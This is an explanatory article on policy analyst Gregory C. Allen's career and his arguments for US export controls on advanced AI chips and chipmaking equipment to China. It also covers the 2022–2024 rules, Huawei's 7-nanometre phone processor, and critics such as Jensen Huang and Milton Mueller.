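# Gregory C. Allen on US–China AI competition and chip export controls

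## Allen's career and early writing on AI and China

Gregory C. Allen is an American policy analyst and former Pentagon official who argues that the United States should keep its most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, including the H20 and H200. Allen has been one of the main public defenders of limits on selling such chips to China since the US government imposed broad restrictions in October 2022. His concern is partly military. In December 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), on National Public Radio, presented his explanation of how American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority.

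### Career

Allen studied political science at Washington University in St. Louis and then took a joint degree in public policy and business administration at Harvard. According to *Gregory C. Allen*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he worked at Samsung, the White House science office, the robot maker iRobot, the consultancy Avascent and the space company Blue Origin, where he headed market analysis and competitive strategy. He was also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, which published his 2019 report on China.

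That same year he joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to speed the adoption of AI across the armed forces. *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (Stevens, 2019) announced the appointment in September. Allen later became the JAIC's director of strategy and policy. In that post, according to CSIS (2022), he oversaw the Pentagon's AI strategy, worked on personnel reform and AI ethics, and met often with foreign governments and militaries, including China's.

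Allen left government in April 2022 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he wrote on autonomous weapons and chips. A year later Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to a new centre on AI and advanced technologies, and CSIS (2023) made Allen its founding director. He held the post until November 2025, when CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta, a former policy official at Google and OpenAI, to succeed him. Allen stayed on as an adviser, and *Gregory Allen*, his profile in the online staff directory The Org, lists his title as "Senior Advisor, AI". He was also the first host of the centre's AI Policy Podcast. In April 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, he announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host.

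### Chips, compute and export controls

Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. An organisation's compute depends on how many AI chips it can use, how fast they are and how well its engineers can link them. Few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs its processors in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

An export control is a rule that bans the sale of a product or technology abroad, or requires a government licence for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS can restrict a type of product regardless of the buyer, or it can restrict particular buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified US goods without a licence. In 2015 BIS added four Chinese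 supercomputing institutions to the list, including the National University of Defense Technology, and the chipmaker Intel could no longer supply processors to upgrade China's fastest supercomputer.

In April 2018, BIS took a harsher measure against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. ZTE had violated US sanctions on Iran and then the terms of its settlement, so BIS banned American firms from supplying it at all. Within weeks ZTE halted its main operations because it had no substitute for American chips. Washington lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a further $1 billion. The episode made a deep impression in Beijing, where Allen arrived that month.

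### The 2017 report and its historical analogies

By then Allen had written at length about AI and national power. Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which he wrote with Taniel Chan, in July 2017. They did the study for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds long-range research for the US intelligence services. They expected AI to change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, and examined its effects on military, information and economic power.

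On the military side, AI would create new capabilities and make existing ones cheap. A commercial drone that can deliver a parcel over a long distance can also deliver a bomb, so weak states and armed groups might acquire precision strike capabilities that only rich militaries had possessed. Skilled hacking might become a largely automated product. Intelligence analysts would be able to sift far more data, but forgers would produce convincing audio and video at low cost, making it harder to know what to trust. The economic argument was based on a comparison with the industrial revolution. If machines do more of the work, population matters less, and a small country with a lead in AI could become more powerful than a larger one.

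Allen and Chan then looked for lessons in four earlier technologies. They concluded from the nuclear case that radical technology pushes governments toward radical policies; American leaders in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic weapons to an international authority. They drew two warnings from aerospace. In 1899 governments agreed to ban bombing from the air, but the ban did not survive the First World War. In 1946 Britain sold Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter that fought Western pilots over Korea. From computing and cyber operations, they learned how much the United States gained from having the leading commercial industry, even when that industry and the government distrusted each other. From biotechnology, they learned that a country's interests can shift with the price of a weapon. The United States gave up biological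 weapons partly because cheap ones would have helped weaker states most.

The two recommended that US policy preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. These aims can conflict, as in the case of the jet engines. Exports can arm a rival, but they also bring in revenue that domestic firms use to stay ahead, so a ban meant to protect the American lead can also weaken it. Much of the later dispute over chips is about how to weigh technological leadership against peaceful and commercial use.

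The nuclear comparison is in some ways the least apt of the four, though it is the most tempting. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, dangerous to handle and have few civilian uses, so inspectors can count them. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy for almost nothing, and the same model may both write advertising copy and sort satellite images. Private companies do most AI research, whereas governments built the bomb. AI also has no threshold as clear as the ability to set off a nuclear explosion, because a state's AI improves by degrees that outsiders struggle to measure.

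Chips fit the analogy better than software does because they are physical, a handful of factories make the best ones, and border officers can in principle stop a shipment. But Nvidia sells them in large numbers for ordinary business use, and newer generations make them less valuable within a few years. Unlike controls on weapons-grade plutonium, chip controls therefore have to separate good buyers from bad ones in a busy commercial market.

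### Four trips to China

In September 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, summarized the 2017 report in a white paper on AI security. Allen cited this in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) as one sign that Chinese officials followed the American debate far more closely than Americans followed theirs.

He gathered material for the new report on four trips in the second half of 2018. In Beijing he attended the World Peace Forum and the Xiangshan Forum, a military conference. He then went to an investment bank's technology conference in Hong Kong and finally joined a fact-finding tour of Shenzhen. He met dozens of people: Foreign Ministry officials, heads of military AI research bodies, think-tank scholars and company executives. He combined what they told him with official texts, above all the State Council's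 2017 AI plan and Made in China 2025, an industrial policy meant to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology.

Several of the people Allen heard worried about an arms race. Fu Ying, vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee in China's legislature, used a keynote speech in July to call for cooperation against the threat AI posed to mankind. One official told Allen privately that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", since states have less reason to hold back when they risk machines instead of soldiers. Others feared that, without agreed norms, governments would misread each other's AI systems and escalate by accident. A senior scholar at a think tank of the People's Liberation Army favoured something like arms control for AI in cyber operations and military robotics, but said the obstacle was that AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

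At the Xiangshan Forum in October, by contrast, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, described AI and information technology as a way to narrow the gap with the world's leading militaries. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms company Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that no people would fight on future battlefields. The Chinese manufacturer Ziyan had already sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed drone, the Blowfish A2, which it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes.

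Allen did not infer from this that the diplomats were lying. He observed that governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. The strongest sign of bad faith he found was an April 2018 position paper in which China supported a United Nations ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. China could then be praised for supporting a ban while it kept developing the weapons.

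Conversations and conference speeches are good evidence of what Chinese officials wanted foreigners to hear, but much weaker evidence of what the government would do in a crisis or what its weapons could do. Allen himself noted that Fu Ying had an important role in promoting Chinese interests to American think tanks. Many of the private remarks are anonymous, so nobody else can check them, and people who attend international forums are not a random sample of China's leadership. Allen conceded that any generalisation about such a large and varied group was "inherently presumptuous".

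A year earlier, Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, had used different evidence. It relies heavily on quantitative measures and on Ding's own translations of Chinese policy texts, which readers can compare with the originals. Allen also drew on translations by Ding and others, so where the two men agree about an official text, they do not confirm each other independently. Allen also cited Ding's count that, of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions. Allen took this limited evidence as a hint that Chinese researchers worried less about the issue than Western ones. The count may equally reflect who received the letter or who felt free to sign it.

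### Semiconductors as the weak point

The evidence is firmer on China's technological weaknesses, because Chinese leaders discussed these among themselves. The four that came up most often in Allen's meetings were in top researchers, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. Tsinghua University counted 977 top AI specialists in China against 5,518 in the United States, but some of the people Allen consulted thought China could manage well enough with large numbers of merely good engineers. Semiconductors were a different kind of problem because a foreign government could cut off the supply.

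Allen illustrated the dependence with DJI, the Shenzhen company that held 74 percent of the world market for consumer drones. American parts, mostly chips, made up about 35 percent of the cost of components in each drone. ZTE had shown what could happen to such a company. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told members of the national legislature that the ban on ZTE was a disaster China must not repeat, and urged the country to develop chips and basic software under its own control. Tan was speaking to his own leaders and had no foreigners to reassure, which makes the speech better evidence than most of what Allen heard at conferences. (A scientist who tells legislators that the country is behind may also be asking for money.)

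AI made the dependence more serious. Allen's CNAS report explained why computing power was becoming the limit in many AI applications, although AI companies had long been judged mainly by their data. Training on very large data sets takes a lot of computation, as does simulating data when real data are scarce. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, was already running 15,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI developers used. Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured most of the world's supply, and China had no major designer or manufacturer of advanced graphics processors. Allen concluded that semiconductors would probably be the focus of national competition in AI, aside from military applications.

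China had more trouble manufacturing advanced chips than designing them. Huawei had designed one of the world's only two smartphone processors that used a 7-nanometre process, a then-new technology that fits more transistors onto a chip, but it needed TSMC to manufacture the processor. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, was only introducing 14-nanometre production in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung. Allen identified two main barriers to catching up: access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which China had to buy abroad, and a shortage of workers who knew how to use it.

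He nevertheless expected the gap to narrow. The Chinese government had put about $20 billion into a first semiconductor fund and reportedly planned more than twice as much for a second. Allen also thought that chips custom-built for AI gave China an opening, because they might perform well even when made with older manufacturing processes. His example was Google's first such chip, which used a 28-nanometre process already available in China and which Google described as 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary graphics processors on AI work. But the Nvidia processor in Google's comparison also used a 28-nanometre process, so the test showed the benefit of specialised design when manufacturing quality was similar, and left open whether design could make up for an older process. Google's chip also could run finished models but not train new ones.

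In 2019 Allen already held most of the premises of his later case for export controls. He held that progress in AI depends on compute, that compute depends on chips China cannot make, and that making those chips requires foreign machines. He also held that commercial success in AI would strengthen China's armed forces and intelligence services, because the big technology companies cooperated with both and Chinese law obliged them to. At the time, however, he mainly advised building up American strength. He wrote that US leaders had better tools for improving their own country's competitiveness than for influencing China's, and that they "should prioritize accordingly".

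In the same report, Allen found that the restrictions on supercomputing centres in 2015 and on ZTE in 2018 had strengthened the Chinese leadership's belief in self-reliance. This effect is the main objection to the chip export controls he later defended. Within days of the ZTE ban, Jack Ma, the co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, said publicly that Americans controlled the market for chips and might suddenly stop selling, so China needed its own core technologies.

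## The case for denying China advanced chips

Besides strengthening China's wish for self-reliance, a ban on American chips gives Chinese chip designers new customers. Critics raised this objection in September 2022, after the US government stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. Until then, Chinese designers had failed to win buyers away from Nvidia, and without buyers they could not afford to catch up. Allen thought the critics' reasoning was sound, but they had seen only part of the policy, because BIS did not publish the rest until October 7. Four days later, Allen's CSIS report *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explained how the new rules would also deny China the software to design AI chips, the machines to manufacture them and the components to build those machines. He defended and criticised the controls in many later reports, and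 in December 2025 he was still testifying about Chinese competition, presenting *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* to a Senate subcommittee.

### Civilian and military buyers

Allen argued for refusing chips even to civilian buyers, such as a Chinese search engine or bank, because Washington had already tried refusing only the military, and the military got the chips anyway. The 2015 ban on Intel's sales to Chinese supercomputing centres ended direct sales to the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies then bought the chips, and the university kept building world-leading supercomputers with the latest banned Intel processors.

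CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* blames resellers inside China, since American companies had obeyed the rule. Chinese government and military buyers openly requested American chips in procurement records, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), Allen and his CSIS colleague Isaac Goldston cited a 2022 Georgetown University study, which found that American firms had designed most of the advanced chips the Chinese military was buying.

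China's leaders also had a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to give the armed forces the best commercial AI. Allen concluded that no seller could reliably tell a civilian buyer from a military one, so the only workable way to prevent military use was to stop selling to anyone in China.

There is strong evidence that chips reached forbidden customers under the old rule. That doesn't settle whether a wider rule would work better, because a shell company can also buy chips abroad, but the wider ban does make smuggling harder. Before October 2022, a reseller could import chips legally and then pass them to a forbidden customer. After that, someone had to smuggle them across a border. The wider ban also cuts off many Chinese firms with no military business.

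### The four chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can deny others access to it. Allen described the October 2022 controls as using four chokepoints at once.

The rule first dealt with AI chips, requiring a licence for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Fast links matter in data centres, where engineers connect thousands of chips to train a large model, so the second condition spared powerful processors meant for single machines such as game consoles. BIS told sellers to expect a refusal, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice. It covered every customer operating in China, including American companies with data centres there, and so closed the resale route that had defeated the military-only rule. Allen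 cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia's CUDA software also discouraged developers from switching, because they would have to solve many hard programming problems that CUDA had already solved for them.

A Chinese firm might respond by designing its own chip. CSIS judged that two Chinese designers, Biren and Cambricon, were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in design quality. But designing a chip with billions of transistors requires specialised software, and the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, were all based in the United States, although the German company Siemens owns Mentor. Because software is easy to pirate, the rule also barred any factory in the world that relied on American software or machines, including TSMC's, from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.

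That left Chinese factories, above all SMIC. The third part of the policy denied them American chipmaking equipment for three types of advanced chip:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, or long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the world's five largest equipment suppliers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the US share of the value added in the industry at 41 percent, with 24 percent each for Europe and Japan. The rule was harsher on factories already making chips beyond these thresholds, cutting them off even from less advanced American machines and barring US citizens and companies from helping them. The machines need spare parts and visiting engineers throughout their working lives, so a supplier can cripple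 a factory by withdrawing support, even after the factory has paid for all its equipment. Allen inferred that Washington wanted to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line out of business.

China could still try to build the machines itself, so the fourth measure stopped American firms from selling components to Chinese equipment makers. Allen considered these components America's most durable advantage, because a Chinese firm without them would have to repeat some seventy years of engineering.

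The design addresses the September 2022 criticism, because lost Nvidia sales do little for a Chinese rival that cannot get its chips made. But some of the four measures are easier to enforce than others. Allen (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told a commission that advises Congress that equipment was the easiest to control, since the machines are large and expensive and need years of support. He said China's most flagrant evasion involved chips, and that it too often succeeded. BIS analysts were looking for evaders mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and Allen asked for another $44.6 million a year for the bureau.

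### A break with earlier practice

Allen (2022), writing in *Time* magazine, treated the 139 pages of new chip export regulations as a turning point in history. For decades Washington had mostly left the chip trade to the market. Where it did restrict chipmaking equipment, it tried to keep China about two generations behind. Allen saw two changes in the new policy. The government now meant to push Chinese manufacturing below the level it had already reached, which he called "strangling with an intent to kill". It also intended to keep the export thresholds fixed, so that the gap would widen as Nvidia's chips improved and China's legal imports did not.

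CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* traces the change in aim to September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. This goes well beyond keeping chips from the Chinese army. A fixed threshold holds back commercial AI in China as much as military AI, so a reader could agree that commercial and military buyers are inseparable and still reject the larger aim. Allen accepted both the premise and the aim. He thought the administration was right to treat AI as decisive for economic and military power, and to doubt that America's lead would last without government action.

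The controls nevertheless did not restrict most of the trade, because chips above the threshold made up a small part of the market and American firms could still sell less advanced products. Allen counted protecting these firms' revenue among the policy's purposes.

### Foreign goods and allied governments

American law does not normally apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. It covers goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made with equipment that is. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so the United States claims authority over the chips they produce. The Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule works because a manufacturer that defies it risks losing the American machines it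 needs.

Dutch and Japanese equipment was harder for Washington to restrict. ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan are two of the five largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment, and ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. If only American firms stopped selling, a Chinese factory could buy many of its replacements from their foreign competitors. By April 2023 Allen had therefore added a fifth element to his account of the policy, which was to keep allies from supplying what American firms no longer sold. The MIT Center for International Studies likewise holds that Washington cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

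Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached a deal with the United States in early 2023 and announced new export controls that March. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment. Neither government named China as the target, and Japan reportedly did not make refusal the default for license applications.

Allen and Goldston compared the laws of the main chip-producing allies with American law and found large gaps:

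- None had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.
- None treated help with advanced chipmaking in China as something its export laws forbade, as the United States does for its own citizens and companies.
- European Union countries had no counterpart to the Entity List, and Japan's list covered only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
- Only Taiwan had anything like a control on advanced chips for China as a whole, and that was partial.

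Most of these systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, can add an item only if every member, including Russia, agrees.

Such gaps had already undermined Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies legally kept supplying the chemicals by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea.

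New legal powers would not be enough, however, because much of the allies' reluctance was political. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 rested on laws those countries already had. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their governments had used existing powers to do things they had thought would require new legislation. ASML's equipment sales to China had grown faster than its sales elsewhere, and China threatened to retaliate. Former US officials also said allied governments did not see how the controls served common security. Allen and Goldston wanted Washington to make that case better, which assumes the allies would agree once they understood it.

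### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

On August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found that SMIC had made the phone's main processor with a 7-nanometre process. American rules had explicitly aimed to prevent this since 2020. In CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Allen called it a legitimate breakthrough, though one that still left SMIC behind the world's best.

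SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government, at American urging, had kept ASML from shipping them to China. The company used older deep ultraviolet machines instead. James explains in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that it relied on multiple patterning. In this technique, a factory prints a single layer of the chip in several passes to make a finer pattern than the machine could print in one. The extra steps slow production and cause defects. TSMC had nevertheless reached mass production at 7 nanometres without extreme ultraviolet machines by 2018. Allen's industry sources put SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that worked, at about 50 percent, compared with 76 percent for TSMC's early production.

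The rest of the production line relied on American technology too. Experts told Allen that Chinese suppliers could make less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. Huawei had probably designed the processor with pirated American software.

Allen put much of the blame for SMIC's acquisition of the machines on the wording of a BIS restriction. When BIS placed SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it promised to refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Almost no machine fits that description, because factories can reuse most of their equipment from one generation to the next, in some cases more than 90 percent of it. Exporters said so in their applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC. The restriction also applied only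 to goods of US origin, so it did not cover many machines that American companies built in Singapore and Malaysia.

The October 2022 rules closed some of these gaps but left others. For most general-purpose equipment, a sale was illegal only if the exporter knew that the buyer would use it for advanced chips, or did not know what the factory made. A buyer could evade this rule by claiming to make older, 28-nanometre chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was lying to its suppliers in this way. Some of Allen's sources said the diversion of parts and materials was rampant, while others called the rumours about complete machines entirely false. Allen found no proof either way and asked the government to investigate.

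The phone is a poor test of the October 2022 controls because SMIC had been developing the process used in it since at least early 2020, and was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. The phone is stronger evidence against the 2020 rules, which had failed at their stated purpose. But attributing every Chinese advance to weak or late controls risks making the argument impossible to disprove. Allen partly avoided this by admitting that even a complete ban on American sales to SMIC might not close its advanced factories. In his view, only sudden restrictions on the whole of China, imposed together by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, offered a clear way to do that.

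### The updates of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia stayed within the October 2022 rules by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its leading A100 and H100 chips but exchanged data at a slower rate, just under the rules' limit. The reported penalty in training large models was 10 to 30 percent, and BIS concluded that the chips were nearly as capable for training.

In October 2023 BIS updated its export controls to cover these chips. Domino Theory's *U.S. Tightens Restrictions on Semiconductors* reports that the update lowered the threshold, restricted more chipmaking equipment and blacklisted 13 Chinese AI firms. The update also applied the chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Allen had warned a year earlier that Chinese cloud companies could buy extra chips for their foreign data centres and smuggle them into China.

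The next big revision, in December 2024, dealt with memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Allen cited an estimate that this memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supplied it in quantity, and Huawei bought it mostly from Samsung for its AI chips. BIS barred sales to China of memory that moved more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Huawei would struggle to find memory for its processors even if SMIC could manufacture them.

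The same package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2024). Some were added to make multiple patterning harder. BIS also put another 140 organisations on the Entity List and greatly widened the foreign direct product rule. The rule could now cover a foreign chipmaking machine if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. Virtually every chip is made with such equipment, so in principle the rule could cover any chipmaking machine in the world.

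BIS exempted allies with equivalent controls from this rule. ASML could still export from the Netherlands under Dutch rules, but would come under American ones if it moved production to a country without such controls. South Korea had no equivalent controls, so the American rule applied to its equipment makers even when they exported from South Korea. Allen presented the exemption as an incentive for Seoul to join the other three governments. He also noted that Seoul might decline, because letting Washington impose the restrictions would lower the risk of Chinese retaliation.

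Allen complained most persistently that controls took effect too slowly. In May 2020 the Trump administration stopped foreign factories from making chips that Huawei had designed, but it did not block Huawei from buying other foreign-made chips until August, and Huawei stockpiled them in the meantime. Chinese chipmakers likewise stockpiled equipment after October 2022. Japan's controls did not take effect until July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands. Equipment makers called such orders "non-market demand" because the buyers were not responding to prices or profits. In the 2023 CSIS report, Allen wrote that the United States had borne "essentially all of the costs" of an aggressive policy without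 getting all of its benefits.

Allen acknowledged that moving faster also has a drawback. Allies want evidence before they restrict their companies, and by the time the evidence is clear, China may have bought what it needs. A sudden American ban avoids that delay but leaves Dutch and Japanese firms free to take the orders. Even the December 2024 rules, which Washington could impose by itself, gave exporters time to comply with the limits on high-bandwidth memory. They had until December 31, four weeks after BIS announced the limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

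## The dispute over whether the controls work

Allen criticizes the rules as late and leaky, but he assumes that better rules would work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the United States would gain more by selling chips to China. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, he told two House committees in December 2026 that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in China, where it could grow and develop its technology and technical standards. Huang thinks America made this mistake with 5G mobile networks.

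His argument is about software as well as sales. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips make those chips more useful to other developers, and developers who have to use Huawei's chips do the same for Huawei. Nvidia defended its sales to China in 2025 by saying they would "help America win the support of developers worldwide", the news site The Decoder reported. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best off when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, so he is not asking for unlimited sales.

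Critics also argue that the controls deprive American firms of revenue they could spend on research. In May 2025 Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry".

Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells chips. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, does not sell them and objects to the controls on broader grounds. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that AI is not a weapon, because most of its uses are civilian, and that its development is not a race with a finish line. He credits open markets with American firms' lead in the digital economy. Washington also treated cryptography as a weapon in the 1990s and tried to control it, but backed off when businesses and civil society protested. American companies now lead that market. Mueller suspects that a few big American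 companies lobby for chip controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors.

Mueller also argues that controls on chokepoints cannot work unless they spread to more and more of the digital economy. The rules have so far followed this pattern, growing from chips and machines to memory and, in November 2026, to rented computing. His account of Beijing fits less well with the case for selling. He points out that the Communist Party discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips, and that China launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024. If Beijing wants self-sufficiency that badly, American sales may not keep China dependent for long. Mueller responds that Chinese companies were willing to buy, and that Washington helped the party by cutting them off.

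### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

In his December 2025 testimony to the Senate, Allen acknowledged that the controls, beginning with the ban on ZTE, had made China's government and companies more eager to build up local equipment suppliers. Beijing directed local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. But greater eagerness does not by itself produce faster progress, and Allen denied that controls always speed up the replacement of foreign technology.

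Allen cites Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, which began a campaign in 2019 to rid itself of American suppliers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, and the company formed partnerships with Chinese equipment makers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so the rules of October 2022 cannot have started the campaign. But the case complicates Allen's argument, because by his own account YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, and the ban on ZTE had given it good reason to be afraid. The early start also does not show whether later controls sped up the effort. That would require comparing how fast YMTC was replacing American machines before and after 2022.

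Huawei's loss of TSMC in 2020 is better evidence for Allen's view. In mid-2019 Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip, the Ascend 910, a year before Nvidia began selling one. It was also preparing to profit from a Communist Party order requiring government agencies and many state-owned firms to replace all foreign technology within three years. Then Washington cut off its access to TSMC, and Huawei could not make enough chips to meet the demand. The control set back a Chinese firm that was replacing American products, and Apple, TSMC and Nvidia all gained.

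Yet Huawei had depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and losing it gave Huawei a reason to work with SMIC, a weaker Chinese manufacturer. SMIC gained an important customer, for which it later made the processor in the Mate 60 Pro. The control may therefore have hurt Chinese chip design but helped Chinese chip manufacturing. It also did not fully cut Huawei off from TSMC. In March 2025 Allen reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the chip's calculating, and that Huawei had obtained them.

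Allen cites solar cells and electric cars as examples of what happens without export controls. The United States never restricted exports of the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. Tesla expanded into manufacturing in China in late 2018, and by late 2024 its Shanghai factory was getting more than 95 percent of its parts locally. Tesla's suppliers now also serve its competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival Chinese firms.

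These cases refute the idea that China builds its own industries only when Washington withholds something. They cannot show what would have happened with chips, and Allen says he does not mean them to. The Tesla comparison also fits chipmaking equipment better than AI chips. Tesla taught its Chinese suppliers by working with them. Foreign equipment makers similarly trained staff at Chinese factories, and Allen's industry sources told him that some did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Nvidia sells finished chips made in Taiwan, and buyers learn much less about manufacturing from them.

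Allen also cites a September 2024 analysis by the investment research firm Bernstein, which expected China to beat its Made in China 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of each field predicts China's progress better than the controls do. However, Washington aimed its controls at some of the hardest fields, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Allen does not think difficulty will stop China forever. He told NPR in May 2024 that even North Korea had eventually built nuclear weapons, and that China might also master extreme ultraviolet lithography, but not quickly or easily.

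On lost revenue, Allen quotes ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, who told analysts in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on global demand for silicon wafers, whichever country processes them. If a Chinese factory cannot buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan or the United States will need it instead.

Allen illustrates his wider argument by imagining that Washington let China buy American nuclear submarines. The sales would bring in revenue, but China would copy the submarines and keep funding its own shipyards. Allen admits that the example is extreme. It also leaves out what makes Huang's case plausible, since navies don't choose submarines for software written by thousands of outside developers, as buyers do with chips. The comparison does help Allen's argument about Beijing's intentions. He sees no American policy that would persuade China to give up its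 goal of replacing American chips, so he wants to make that goal as expensive and complicated as possible.

### Do American chips still matter to Chinese AI?

Refusing Chinese companies Nvidia's chips would achieve little if they could do as well with Huawei's. In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a leading model despite the controls, but it had trained the model on Nvidia chips, as Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* points out. To many people the release seemed to show that the controls didn't work. It did show that good engineers can do a lot with limited hardware, but it was much weaker evidence of what they could do without American hardware.

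DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen takes this as the penalty for training on Nvidia's H800 instead of its H100, though earlier reports put that penalty at only 10 to 30 percent. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem, and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse slow progress, but they have little to gain from telling Washington that its policy works.

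The next dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the October 2023 limits. It calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but has fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Former US officials argued that the H20 would help Chinese military AI, while Nvidia said it would not enhance anyone's military capabilities. The Trump administration blocked the chip in the spring of 2025 and reversed itself that summer. By then Nvidia had reported billions in losses on unsold stock, and Huang had called the ban a "failure" that only strengthened competitors like Huawei. US officials said they were relaxing the controls to revive negotiations with China, so the reversal is not evidence of which side was right about the chip.

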